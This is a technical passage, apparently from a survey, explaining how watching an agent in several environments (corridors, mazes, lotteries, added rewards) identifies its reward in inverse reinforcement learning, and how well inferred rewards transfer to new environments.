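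Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the left-hand side is zero everywhere only when $v$ or $\tilde v$ is constant. Each bracket on the left is a potential-shaping term, up to sign, so the condition means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is potential shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues prove that in a value-distinguishing pair, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no reward is consistent with both. The scale is no longer ambiguous, because $\lambda$ fixes the units.

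This requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. If it may also depend on the next state, shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities, and the observer can detect it only by changing the discount factor.

The corridor shows how the second environment helps. The agent in cell 1 stepped right twice as often as it stayed, and the observer couldn't tell whether it did so for the immediate reward or for what followed. Suppose the observer seals each cell with walls, so that every action leaves the agent where it is. All actions in a cell then have the same future, so how often the agent chooses each one depends only on immediate rewards. If it now chooses all three actions equally often, stepping right gives no more immediate reward than staying, and being in cell 2 is worth $0.77\lambda$ more than being in cell 1. If it still pushes right twice as often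 as it stays, the step is worth $0.69\lambda$ more than staying, and the two cells are equally valuable.

The change can also be in how patient the agent is. Cao and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward when given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. An experimenter can't easily make an agent less patient, but can get the same effect by ending the task with a fixed probability after each step.

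### Checking a pair of environments in advance

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly because it refers to all possible functions $v$ and $\tilde v$. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduced it to a rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action $a$, they place the matrix $I - \gamma P_a$ for the first environment next to $I - \tilde\gamma \tilde P_a$ for the second, then stack the results for all the actions. The pair is value-distinguishing if and only if the stacked matrix has rank (the number of independent columns) $2|S| - 1$. The rank can never reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to the reward changes the values in both environments without changing either policy.

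The calculation doesn't use the agent's behaviour, so the observer can run it before the experiment. In the corridor, the required rank is 5. Pairing the open corridor with the sealed one gives that rank, while pairing it with the corridor that has a wall between cells 2 and 3 gives only 4. That wall doesn't affect moves into or out of cell 1, so the observer still can't tell whether the agent likes stepping out of cell 1 or likes where the step leads. A wall between cells 1 and 2 leaves the same doubt about cell 3. But if the observer watches the agent once with each wall, the rank is 5.

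A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can raise the matrix's rank from 4 to 5, so a rank test on them can mislead. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. If every estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the true pair is value-distinguishing whenever that singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor. For the open and sealed corridors, the singular value is about 0.116, so the condition holds for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.05.

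Cao and colleagues point out that the same number governs how far errors in the observed frequencies spread. With the open and sealed corridors, an error in the right-hand side of the equations can grow about ninefold in the inferred values. The open corridor with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 also passes the rank test, but errors can then grow more than eightyfold, so an observer with ordinary data would learn little from the second environment.

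Rolland and colleagues extend the test to any number of environments. For three environments, the required rank is $3|S| - 1$. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed, each with the required rank of 35.

Environments from real applications can fail to identify the reward, however many the observer tries, if the state includes something the agent can't influence. For example, an agent's choices can't show that it loves sunshine if they don't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They could still recover the reward by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and new investment. An observer with complete control could also solve the problem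 in the weather example by letting the agent choose the weather.

### What a second environment can refute

For the noisy agent in a single environment, every policy that gives all actions nonzero probability fits some action-dependent reward. With two environments, the check can fail because the equations can have no solution, in which case no single reward fits both policies. This is the second outcome in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Constant rewards don't guarantee a solution, since they don't fit every policy a noisy agent might follow.

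The corridor has nine equations. The rank is the number of them that help to determine the values, and the rest are conditions that the two policies must satisfy if they share a reward. The table shows the result when the first environment is the open corridor.

| Second environment | Rank | Numbers still free in the reward | Conditions on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open corridor again | 3 | 3 | 6 |
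| Wall between cells 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Sealed cells | 5 | 1 (a constant) | 4 |

An observer who repeats the same environment learns nothing new about the reward, but gets the strictest test of whether the reward has stayed the same, since the agent must behave identically both times. As the environments become more different, the observer learns more about the reward but has a weaker test of whether it has changed. Some test is always possible, because any pair of environments has at least $|S|(|A|-2) + 1$ conditions left over for it.

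One of the four conditions for the sealed cells is that, in cell 1, the agent must go left and stay in the same ratio in both corridors, because the two actions have the same result in each. Another is the same condition for staying and going right in cell 3. The other two relate a step to a neighbouring cell to the step back. Suppose the agent chooses all actions equally often in the sealed cells, and in the open corridor steps right from cell 1 twice as often as it stays. Cell 2 must then be worth $0.77\lambda$ more than cell 1, so in cell 2 of the open corridor the agent must stay twice as often as it goes left. If it stays and goes left equally often there, no reward fits its behaviour.

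With real data the frequencies never satisfy the conditions exactly, so the observer needs a statistical test to tell whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. A clear failure could mean that the reward changed, that the agent became more careless in the unfamiliar environment, which would change $\lambda$, or that the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead. Rolland and colleagues set this question aside by assuming that a common reward exists. Because they allow the observations to come from different agents, that assumption is stronger in their setting than in Amin and Singh's.

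If an agent is exactly optimal, observing it in a second environment can't refute the hypothesis that it has the same reward in both, because constant rewards fit any behaviour. At most, the observer can find that only constant rewards fit, as happened with the mistaken lottery. That result does refute the hypothesis if the observer assumes that the agent cares about something, and so that its reward isn't constant.

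### Does the agent see the new environment as the observer does?

All of these results assume that a state gives the same reward in every environment, so the method only works if the observer can change where actions lead without changing what the agent cares about. Adding a wall may break this assumption, because an animal may dislike being in a sealed cell even if it was content there when the way out was open. The observer could treat "cell 1, sealed" and "cell 1, open" as different states, but then the two environments would have no states in common, and the observer could not use behaviour in one to learn about rewards in the other.

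The agent also has to know the new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions do. If those beliefs are wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too. Suppose the agent with $R_1 = 0.3$ believes that every lottery's chance of leading to cell 3 is 0.1 lower than it really is. It will refuse any lottery with a true chance below 0.4, and the observer will conclude that $R_1$ is 0.4.

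A person can read the odds, and an engineer can give a planning program the transition probabilities, but an animal has to learn them by trial and error. To estimate the odds of an even lottery with a standard error of one percentage point, it would have to try that lottery about 2,500 times, and the example with 1,024 states has 1,022 lotteries in each environment of the second stage. Until the animal has learned the odds, its choices reflect its ignorance of them as well as its reward.

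Small departures from the assumed model needn't make the inferred reward useless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies entropy-regularised agents whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, and bounds how much return someone would lose by acting on the inferred reward in another environment. If the agent isn't optimal in the assumed sense, for example because the observer has the wrong $\lambda$, the bound grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of that optimum.

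But an agent can be badly wrong about its environment and still pass the check. Suppose it doesn't notice that the observer has sealed the cells and keeps acting as it did in the open corridor. The right-hand side of every equation is then zero. Because the pair is value-distinguishing, the values must be constant, and the inferred reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a constant. The observer concludes that the agent likes the actions themselves, and most likes those it takes most often. All the conditions hold, and the answer is unique up to a constant, but it contains no information about cell 3. More environments wouldn't help, because an agent that really had this reward would also behave the same way in all of them. To tell the two agents apart, the observer needs other evidence of whether the agent knows what has changed.

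## What can be learned with control over only part of the environment?

A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't offer the mouse a lottery between any two cells. Most observers can similarly choose only from a limited *menu* of environments, such as all the mazes that walls could form on a given floor.

An observer who tried every available environment would be left with the rewards that lie in every environment's feasible set. Trying only some of them imposes fewer constraints, so it can't leave a smaller set. Amin and Singh therefore regard trying every environment as the best a restricted observer could hope for. Choosing environments well reduces the number of experiments, but not the ambiguity that remains after trying them all.

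### Walls, delays and lotteries

Suppose the corridor agent's true reward is $(0, 0.5, 1)$, and the observer wants to find $R_2$ on the scale where the worst cell has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. What the observer can learn about $R_2$ depends on which parts of the environment they can change.

An observer who can only add walls has a menu of four corridors. In the open corridor, the agent walks to cell 3, which as before requires $R_2 \leq R_3$ and $R_1 \leq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. With a wall between cells 2 and 3, it moves from cell 1 to cell 2 and stays, so $R_1 \leq R_2$. With a wall between cells 1 and 2, it moves from cell 2 to cell 3, so $R_2 \leq R_3$. With both walls, it has no choices to make. All of this together amounts to

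$$R_1 \leq R_2 \leq R_3.$$

The observer learns only the order of the three cells' rewards. Agents with the rewards $(0, 0.01, 1)$ and $(0, 0.99, 1)$ behave identically in all four corridors, so $R_2$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 no matter how long the observer watches.

Now suppose the observer can insert $m$ empty cells between cells 2 and 3 and knows that an empty cell gives a reward of 0, the same as cell 1. An agent in cell 2 can stay there forever or walk through the empty cells to cell 3. The returns are

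$$10R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2 + 0.9^{m+1} \times 10.$$

Leaving is at least as good as staying exactly when $0.9^m \geq R_2$. With $R_2 = 0.5$, the agent leaves when $m = 6$, because $0.9^6$ is 0.531, and stays when $m = 7$, because $0.9^7$ is 0.478. So $R_2$ lies between 0.478 and 0.531. Other values of $m$ and the agent's choices inside the empty cells can't narrow this range, because they show only whether $R_2$ is above or below a whole power of 0.9, and no other power falls inside it. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would leave at 68 empty cells and stay at 69, which would narrow the range to a width of about 0.005.

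This measurement depends on the empty cells being worth 0 to the agent. If each gave a reward of 0.1, the agent would still leave at $m = 7$ and first stay at $m = 8$. The observer would conclude that $R_2$ lies between 0.430 and 0.478, a range that excludes the true value.

An observer who can offer lotteries between cells 1 and 3 can compare $R_2$ with any probability $p$, not just with powers of 0.9. Each lottery halves the range of possible values for $R_2$, so ten lotteries reduce its width to less than 0.001.

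| What the observer can change | What the agent's choices compare | Final range for $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | $R_2$ with $R_1$ and with $R_3$ | 0 to 1 |
| Number of empty cells | $R_2$ with powers of 0.9 | 0.478 to 0.531 |
| Lotteries | $R_2$ with any probability | as narrow as desired |

These ranges are for an exactly optimal agent. If the agent is entropy-regularised and the observer knows $\lambda$, watching it once with each wall is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, by the rank calculation in the last section.

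### Choosing the next environment by volume

When each experiment is expensive, the observer wants to approach the ceiling quickly. Amin and Singh's rule chooses the environment that is sure to eliminate the most rewards. Let $K$ be the set of rewards, within fixed bounds, that fit everything seen so far. For each environment $E$, the observer considers every policy $\pi$ that the agent might show there if its reward is in $K$, and calculates how much of the volume of $K$ that policy would remove. The smallest of these amounts is the reduction that $E$ guarantees, and the rule picks the environment with the largest guarantee:

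$$\max_{E}\; \min_{R \in K}\; \min_{\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(E,R)} \Big[\mathrm{vol}(K) - \mathrm{vol}\big(K \cap K(E,\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)$ is the set of optimal policies for $R$ in $E$, and $K(E,\pi)$ is the feasible set if the agent shows $\pi$ in $E$.

For the observer who can only add walls, with rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantees are:

| Environment | As the first experiment | After the open corridor |
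|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.667 | 0 |
| Wall between cells 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Wall between cells 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both walls | 0 | 0 |

The rule starts with the open corridor because even its least informative result, an agent that gathers in cell 2, would leave only a third of the cube. The agent walks right, which leaves a volume of 0.317. The rule then adds the wall between cells 2 and 3, and the agent's choice of cell 2 over cell 1 reduces the volume to 0.167. No other experiment would reduce it further, so this observer reaches the ceiling after two experiments.

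The table also shows why the removed volume is *submodular*, which means that an observation never removes more later than it would have removed earlier. The wall between cells 1 and 2 guarantees a reduction of 0.5 at the start but nothing after the open corridor, which has already shown that cell 3 is at least as good as cell 2. In general, a new observation removes the rewards that fit all earlier observations but not the new one. Having more earlier observations can only make this group smaller.

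Amin and Singh use submodularity to show that choosing environments greedily, one at a time, isn't much worse than planning ahead. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to remove with $n$ environments, and suppose the greedy rule has removed a volume of $f$ so far. Some environment must then guarantee a further reduction of at least $(\mathrm{OPT}_n - f)/n$. If none did, the agent could respond to every environment in a way that removed less than this. By submodularity, $n$ such responses together would remove less than a further $\mathrm{OPT}_n - f$, so no strategy could guarantee $\mathrm{OPT}_n$.

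Each greedy step therefore closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining shortfall. After $B$ steps the shortfall is at most $\mathrm{OPT}_n e^{-B/n}$, which falls to $\epsilon$ when

$$B = n \ln\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_n}{\epsilon}.$$

To come within 1% of the best strategy for five environments, the greedy rule needs at most 24.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when there are many states. For a reward with 100 entries, narrowing the range of one entry to 1% of its original width removes 99% of the volume but leaves the other 99 entries as uncertain as before. Halving the range of every entry leaves only $2^{-100}$ of the volume. To match that reduction with a shortfall of at most $2^{-100}$, the formula requires about 69 times as many environments as the best strategy uses.

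### The maze experiment

Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid where the observer could only add walls. In each run, one random cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The observer had to find the six rewarding cells and work out that one was worth ten times as much as each of the others.

In a grid, unlike in the corridor, walls can reveal such ratios because they can delay the agent by forcing a detour. An agent standing on a cell worth 1 leaves for the cell worth 10 if at most ten empty cells lie on the way, since $0.8^{10} \times 10$ is about 1.07. With eleven, the product is about 0.86, so the agent stays.

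The error in the table is the largest difference between the inferred and the true reward in any cell, averaged over 20 runs.

| How the observer chose mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze found | 1 | above 5 |
| Best method that ignored earlier results | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze figure is the best result from 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the selection rule. The methods that ignored earlier results placed walls at random, either with the same probability everywhere or with a different density for each row and column. An observer who found the cell worth 10 but missed one of the cells worth 1 would have an error of at least 1, so an error of 0.97 is hardly better than missing a cell. The random methods seemed to stop improving, while the greedy rule was still improving after 25 mazes.

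The experiment only approximates the greedy rule. The grid has 180 places for inner walls, which allows $2^{180}$ mazes. In each round, Amin and Singh drew ten mazes at random and chose the best. They also replaced the exact volumes and the search over all rewards in $K$ with a sample of 1,000 rewards, drawn by a random walk inside $K$. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but choosing the best of ten mazes evidently still made a large difference.

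In a second version, the observer saw only trajectories, so Amin and Singh filled in the agent's unobserved actions arbitrarily when estimating the volume. This approximation can overstate how much an experiment would reveal, because the rewards that fit one completed policy are only some of those that fit the trajectory.

All the methods used a version of Ng and Russell's selection rule to choose one reward from the final set, so the comparison between ways of choosing mazes is fair. But the rule favours rewards with many zeros, and 94 of the 100 true rewards were zero. The errors might be larger for an agent that cares a little about every cell.

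### Choosing the next environment by expected loss

A large reduction in volume may concern rewards that hardly affect what anyone should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment in which the observer's present uncertainty would be most costly. The observer keeps a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. In any environment $T$, some policy has the smallest average loss over that distribution. The observer picks the environment where even this policy does worst:

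$$\max_{T}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\,\big].$$

The bracketed term is the suboptimality gap of $\pi$ under $R$ in $T$. As with the centroid earlier, the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward.

Suppose that the observer can insert empty cells, the agent starts in cell 2, and $R_2$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The loss from choosing wrongly between leaving and staying is $9\,|R_2 - 0.9^m|$. The smallest average loss is largest with seven empty cells (1.03, compared with 0.99 for six), so the observer tries seven. The agent stays, which shows that $R_2$ is at least 0.478. If the observer treats every value in the remaining range as equally likely and follows the same rule, the next experiments use three empty cells, then five, then six. The agent leaves each time. After four experiments, the range is 0.478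 to 0.531, the narrowest that inserting empty cells can give.

At that point, all the remaining values of $R_2$ lead to the same behaviour, so the expected loss is zero in every corridor on the menu. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when the largest expected loss is zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment on the menu. The observer who can only add walls therefore does not need to know the exact value of $R_2$ once they know the order of the cells, provided they act only in those four corridors.

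The first experiment used a maze with three goals, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The observer could place obstacles and saw two trajectories per maze. In a fixed maze, the agent always went to the nearest goal, so the observer never learned about the others. The rule placed obstacles that sent the agent to a goal it hadn't yet visited. After three mazes, the inferred reward showed all three goals and most of the lava. Random obstacles didn't reveal all the goals, and some closed the agent in completely.

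For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the probability distribution with a few reward estimates, one from each environment tried so far. They tested this on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity they could alter. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The table shows the average performance of a new policy trained on the inferred reward across the 20 available environments, where 100 is the demonstrator's level and 0 is the level of random actions.

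| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68 | 52 | 33 |
| Hopper | 63 | 59 | 38 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 40 | 29 |
| Swimmer | 80 | 45 | 40 |

Using several environments helped in every task, but choosing them carefully made a clear difference only in the maze and the Swimmer task. The Swimmer score has a standard error of 19, and a program that copied the demonstrator's actions scored 124 there, so the task hardly required inferring a reward. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds.

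### A noisy agent and a fixed menu

The previous two rules have no guarantee on how many demonstrations the observer needs when it sees only noisy samples of the agent's behaviour. Villin and colleagues give one for entropy-regularised agents. They measure how informative an environment is about a change to the reward by how strongly that change would affect the agent's behaviour there. If a change would have no effect in any of the available environments, no number of demonstrations can detect it. All other changes are detectable. Together they form what Villin and colleagues call the joint identifiable subspace, which is the most the observer can learn from a noisy agent.

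Their algorithm first cycles through the whole menu to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the environment that reveals most about the changes that earlier demonstrations have covered least. After the first phase, the largest loss in any environment on the menu shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the menu can reveal, not on the number of environments, because redundant environments add no new dimensions. If only one of 100 environments were informative, an observer who kept cycling through the menu would use 99% of the demonstrations on the others.

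In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes this way did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did after 100. The version tested skipped the first phase, which the theorem requires. The version that included it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. On randomly generated menus of ten environments, the advantage disappeared when all ten gave the same information about the reward.

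The algorithm often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, a noisy agent chooses each action equally often, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is better than another. The observer couldn't draw this conclusion from an exactly optimal agent, because an optimal agent that is indifferent between cells could behave in any way.

### When someone else chooses the tasks

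An assistant that learns a person's preferences while working for them can't choose its tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study this case in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the person's reward in each task is the sum of a part that the observer knows and that varies between tasks, and an unknown part that stays the same. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parking in a given space, and the unknown part might include courtesy towards other drivers.

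If the observer can choose the known part of the reward, it can replace the lotteries. In the open corridor, suppose the agent has reward $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and the observer adds 0.4 for each step in cell 2. The agent still leaves for cell 3, because $0.9$ is less than 1. If the observer adds 0.6 instead, the agent stays. The difference between $R_3$ and $R_2$ is therefore between 0.4 and 0.6, and the observer can keep halving this range by testing other added rewards. These tests also fix the units of the reward, and they don't require changing the floor. Amin and colleagues describe an environment in which this search runs for every state at once, so the number of tasks grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, but not with the number of states.

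In their other setting, someone else chooses the tasks and may even be trying to make the observer fail. The observer proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses more than $\epsilon$ compared with the person's own, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates what they would have done. (Amin and colleagues multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so $\epsilon$ is a loss per step.)

The observer keeps an ellipsoid that contains the person's true reward and always acts as if the reward were the one at its centre. After a mistake, the observer knows two things. Under the true reward, the person's policy is better than the observer's, and under the central reward it isn't. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a known plane through the centre. The observer discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. This reduces the volume at least by a factor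 of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown entries. The cuts never remove rewards within $\epsilon/2$ of the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this allows 48 mistakes with three states, if one state's reward is fixed at 0 as a reference. With 100 states it allows about 119,000, which is too many for a person to put up with.

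Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force the observer to make on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. The adversary asks about one entry of the reward at a time and sets the known part so that both answers are equally likely, given what the observer has learned. The observer is wrong about half the time, and each question only halves the range of possible values for one entry. The best possible bound therefore grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically in $d$.

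An observer can make few mistakes without having identified the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the observer can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything else. The central reward is guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, up to a constant, only if no possible task could produce another mistake.

Between these extremes, the environment may stay the same while the observer chooses extra rewards to give the agent. How accurately the observer can infer the agent's own reward then depends on how much the available policies differ in the time they spend in each state. The conveyor belt from the first section carries the agent to the right whatever it does, so all policies have the same occupancy measure and the observer learns nothing about the agent's reward, whatever extra rewards it chooses.

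### States the agent can't reach

Some uncertainty remains even if the observer chooses well from the menu. Cao and colleagues note that behaviour can't identify the reward of a state that the agent can't reach. If the wall between cells 2 and 3 were permanent and the agent were on the left, no other change to the corridor would reveal $R_3$.

Being able to reach a state isn't always enough. If the agent always leaves its starting state after one step and can never return, that state's reward affects no decision. Cao and colleagues also describe environments that force the agent through groups of states in a fixed rotation. Suppose a courier is in a depot on every even step and on the road on every odd step. If we add 1 to the reward of every depot and subtract $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, from the reward of every stretch of road, the discounted changes cancel over each pair of steps and the courier's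 choices stay the same. The old and new rewards differ by potential shaping, even though both depend only on the state. This was impossible in the corridor because the agent could stay in place. The observer can separate the two rewards only if some available environment breaks the rotation, for example by letting the courier wait in a depot.

A different problem arises if the agent could reach a state but doesn't. In Amin and colleagues' version with trajectories, the person demonstrates from the state where the observer went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never pass through it. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study an observer who chooses the most informative situations and collects longer trajectories from them. Choosing where demonstrations start fills gaps in the observed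 policy, but for an optimal agent in the open corridor it can't separate $(0, 0, 1)$ from $(0.5, 0, 1)$, since both fit the complete policy.

### Environments that are nearly the same

If the observer can change the environment only slightly, a noisy agent's action frequencies also change only slightly. This difference shrinks roughly in proportion to the change in the environment, but the sampling error doesn't. A change one tenth as large therefore needs about a hundred times as many observations for the same accuracy. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 were a poor pair in the last section for the same reason.

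An exactly optimal agent usually doesn't respond to a slight change in its environment. With $R_2 = 0.5$, it leaves cell 2 if there are six or fewer empty cells and stays if there are seven. The observer learns the most from the environments with six and seven empty cells, where the agent's choice changes.

### Limits on the agent

Rules that limit the agent can also hide its preferences. In the earlier example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a rule allows the second of two actions at most 75% of the time. Suppose the actions have rewards of 0 and 2 and the agent is noisy, with $\lambda = 1$. Without the rule, it would take the second action 88% of the time, so with the rule it takes that action 75% of the time, the most the rule allows.

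An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, instead of 2. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. The rule therefore removes the main advantage of watching a noisy agent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the rule has the same effect as a penalty on the restricted action. Here the penalty is $2 - 1.10 = 0.90$, and the unaware observer has inferred the reward minus this penalty.

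Changing the limit can expose it. If the rule allowed the action 80% of the time, the unaware observer would infer a difference of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. No single reward fits both results, which shows that something is wrong with the observer's assumptions. Removing the rule would reveal the true difference of 2. But if the rule is the same throughout the menu, neither comparison is possible.

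### Changes the agent misperceives

Like free design, all these methods assume that the agent knows which environment it is in. Suppose the true reward is $(0.5, 0, 1)$ and the agent doesn't notice a new wall between cells 2 and 3. It walks from cell 1 to cell 2 and keeps trying to move right, but the wall keeps it in cell 2. The observer sees the agent leave cell 1 and settle in cell 2, and wrongly concludes that $R_1 \leq R_2$. This conclusion is compatible with everything the agent does in the open corridor, so the consistency check doesn't reveal the error.

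Mistakes about distance have a similar effect. If an agent with the reward $(0, 0.5, 1)$ always underestimates the number of empty cells by two, it leaves cell 2 when there are eight empty cells and stays when there are nine. The observer concludes that $R_2$ is between 0.387 and 0.430. If the agent always overestimates the number by two, the inferred range is 0.590 to 0.656. Both ranges exclude the true value of 0.5.

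An agent that underestimates the distance sets off, learns how long the walk is, and may choose differently next time, which the observer would notice. An agent that overestimates the distance stays in cell 2, so experience never corrects its belief. The observer can prevent this by leading the agent through each new corridor before recording its choices.

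## Does a reward that passes predict behaviour in new situations?

The rewards $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ both fit an agent that walks to cell 3 and stays there. Suppose the first is the agent's true reward, but the observer has settled on the second. If steps sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, the observer still predicts its behaviour correctly as long as steps succeed at least one time in nine. Below that rate, the observer predicts that an agent in cell 1 will stay there, because staying is better under the second reward, but the agent keeps trying to walk right.

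A wall between cells 2 and 3 exposes the error. The agent settles in cell 2, but the observer expects to find it in cell 1. A robot acting for the agent with the inferred reward would reduce the agent's return by 4.5, whether it started in cell 1 or cell 2.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward that fits behaviour in one environment can't be guaranteed to predict behaviour in another. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some reward that fits perfectly in the first environment has the wrong optimal policies in the second. The theorem covers optimal agents that show all their best actions, as well as the two standard models of noisy agents.

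The error can also be as large as possible. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The maximum distance is 1, which is the distance between a reward and its negative. However similar the two environments are, some pairs of rewards that both fit the observed behaviour in the first environment are at distance 1 in the second.

Their example is a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it lands one cell to the right, or diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Consider two rewards:

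- The first gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left, and 0 otherwise.
- The second gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left.

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. If the grid dries out and every move works as intended, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

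Changing the discount factor has the same effect as assuming the wrong one. Shaping terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.9 no longer cancel at 0.89, and they can be arbitrarily large.

These are worst cases, and they rely on rewards of unusual form or size. In the corridor, where rewards depend only on the state and range from 0 to 1, the wrong reward still predicted behaviour correctly after a large change in how often steps succeed. If the observer has reason to expect certain kinds of reward, such as simple or sparse ones, Skalse and Abate suggest analysing only that set. An inference that is reliable for rewards in the set is then reliable with high probability overall.

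They also show that a reward transfers to all new transition probabilities if the observer knows it for each state, action and next state, up to potential shaping and a positive scale factor. The shaping cancels out whatever the probabilities are. Knowing only the reward averaged over next states is not enough, because that average depends on the old probabilities.

### How different must the training environments be?

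Watching the agent in two environments can remove this ambiguity if the pair is value-distinguishing. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition is too weak when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

Their counterexample has two states, A and B, and two actions. The agent is entropy-regularised, and its true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. In the first environment, it lands in A with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, it lands in A with probability 0.25, except that one action in A raises this probability to $0.25 + \beta$. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing for every positive $\beta$.

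Suppose the observer infers the opposite reward, −1 in B and 0 in A. In the first environment, this reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, because the agent's actions make no difference and it chooses at random. In the second, with $\beta = 0.01$, $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent avoids the special action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% under the opposite reward. It would take about 50,000 observed choices to tell these apart reliably. But in a new environment where the agent can choose whether to leave B, it stays there on 66% of its visits, whereas the opposite reward predicts 36%.

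Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that amount to potential shaping form a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. The two subspaces always share one direction, the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is zero. The *second principal angle*, $\theta_2$, measures how close they come to sharing another. If the agent's loss under the inferred reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$ in both training environments, then acting on that reward in any new environment loses at most

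$$\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the noise model and the range of possible rewards. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

The second angle between the open and sealed corridors is 42 degrees. If we instead pair the open corridor with one where steps fail 10% of the time, this angle is only 0.3 degrees. The new pair is also value-distinguishing, but its bound is about 17,000 times as large as the first pair's, other things being equal.

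A second theorem covers an observer who has seen only one environment. The inferred reward works well in new environments close enough to the old one, as measured by the *largest* angle between the two subspaces. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that the smallest change can ruin a prediction, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards. The limit keeps the shaping terms from growing without bound, so a small mismatch between environments causes only a small loss.

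The constants in these guarantees are too large for practical use. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factors $|A|^{2+H}$ and $\exp(2RH/\lambda)$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $R$ is the largest possible reward. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and $R$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the product of these two factors alone is more than $10^{14}$. The exponential factor grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, which makes the agent less noisy.

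The angle is still useful for comparing pairs of environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a windy grid, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each of two agents, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more, and the inferred rewards worked better both in a south wind, which neither agent had experienced, and on a calm grid with shifted controls.

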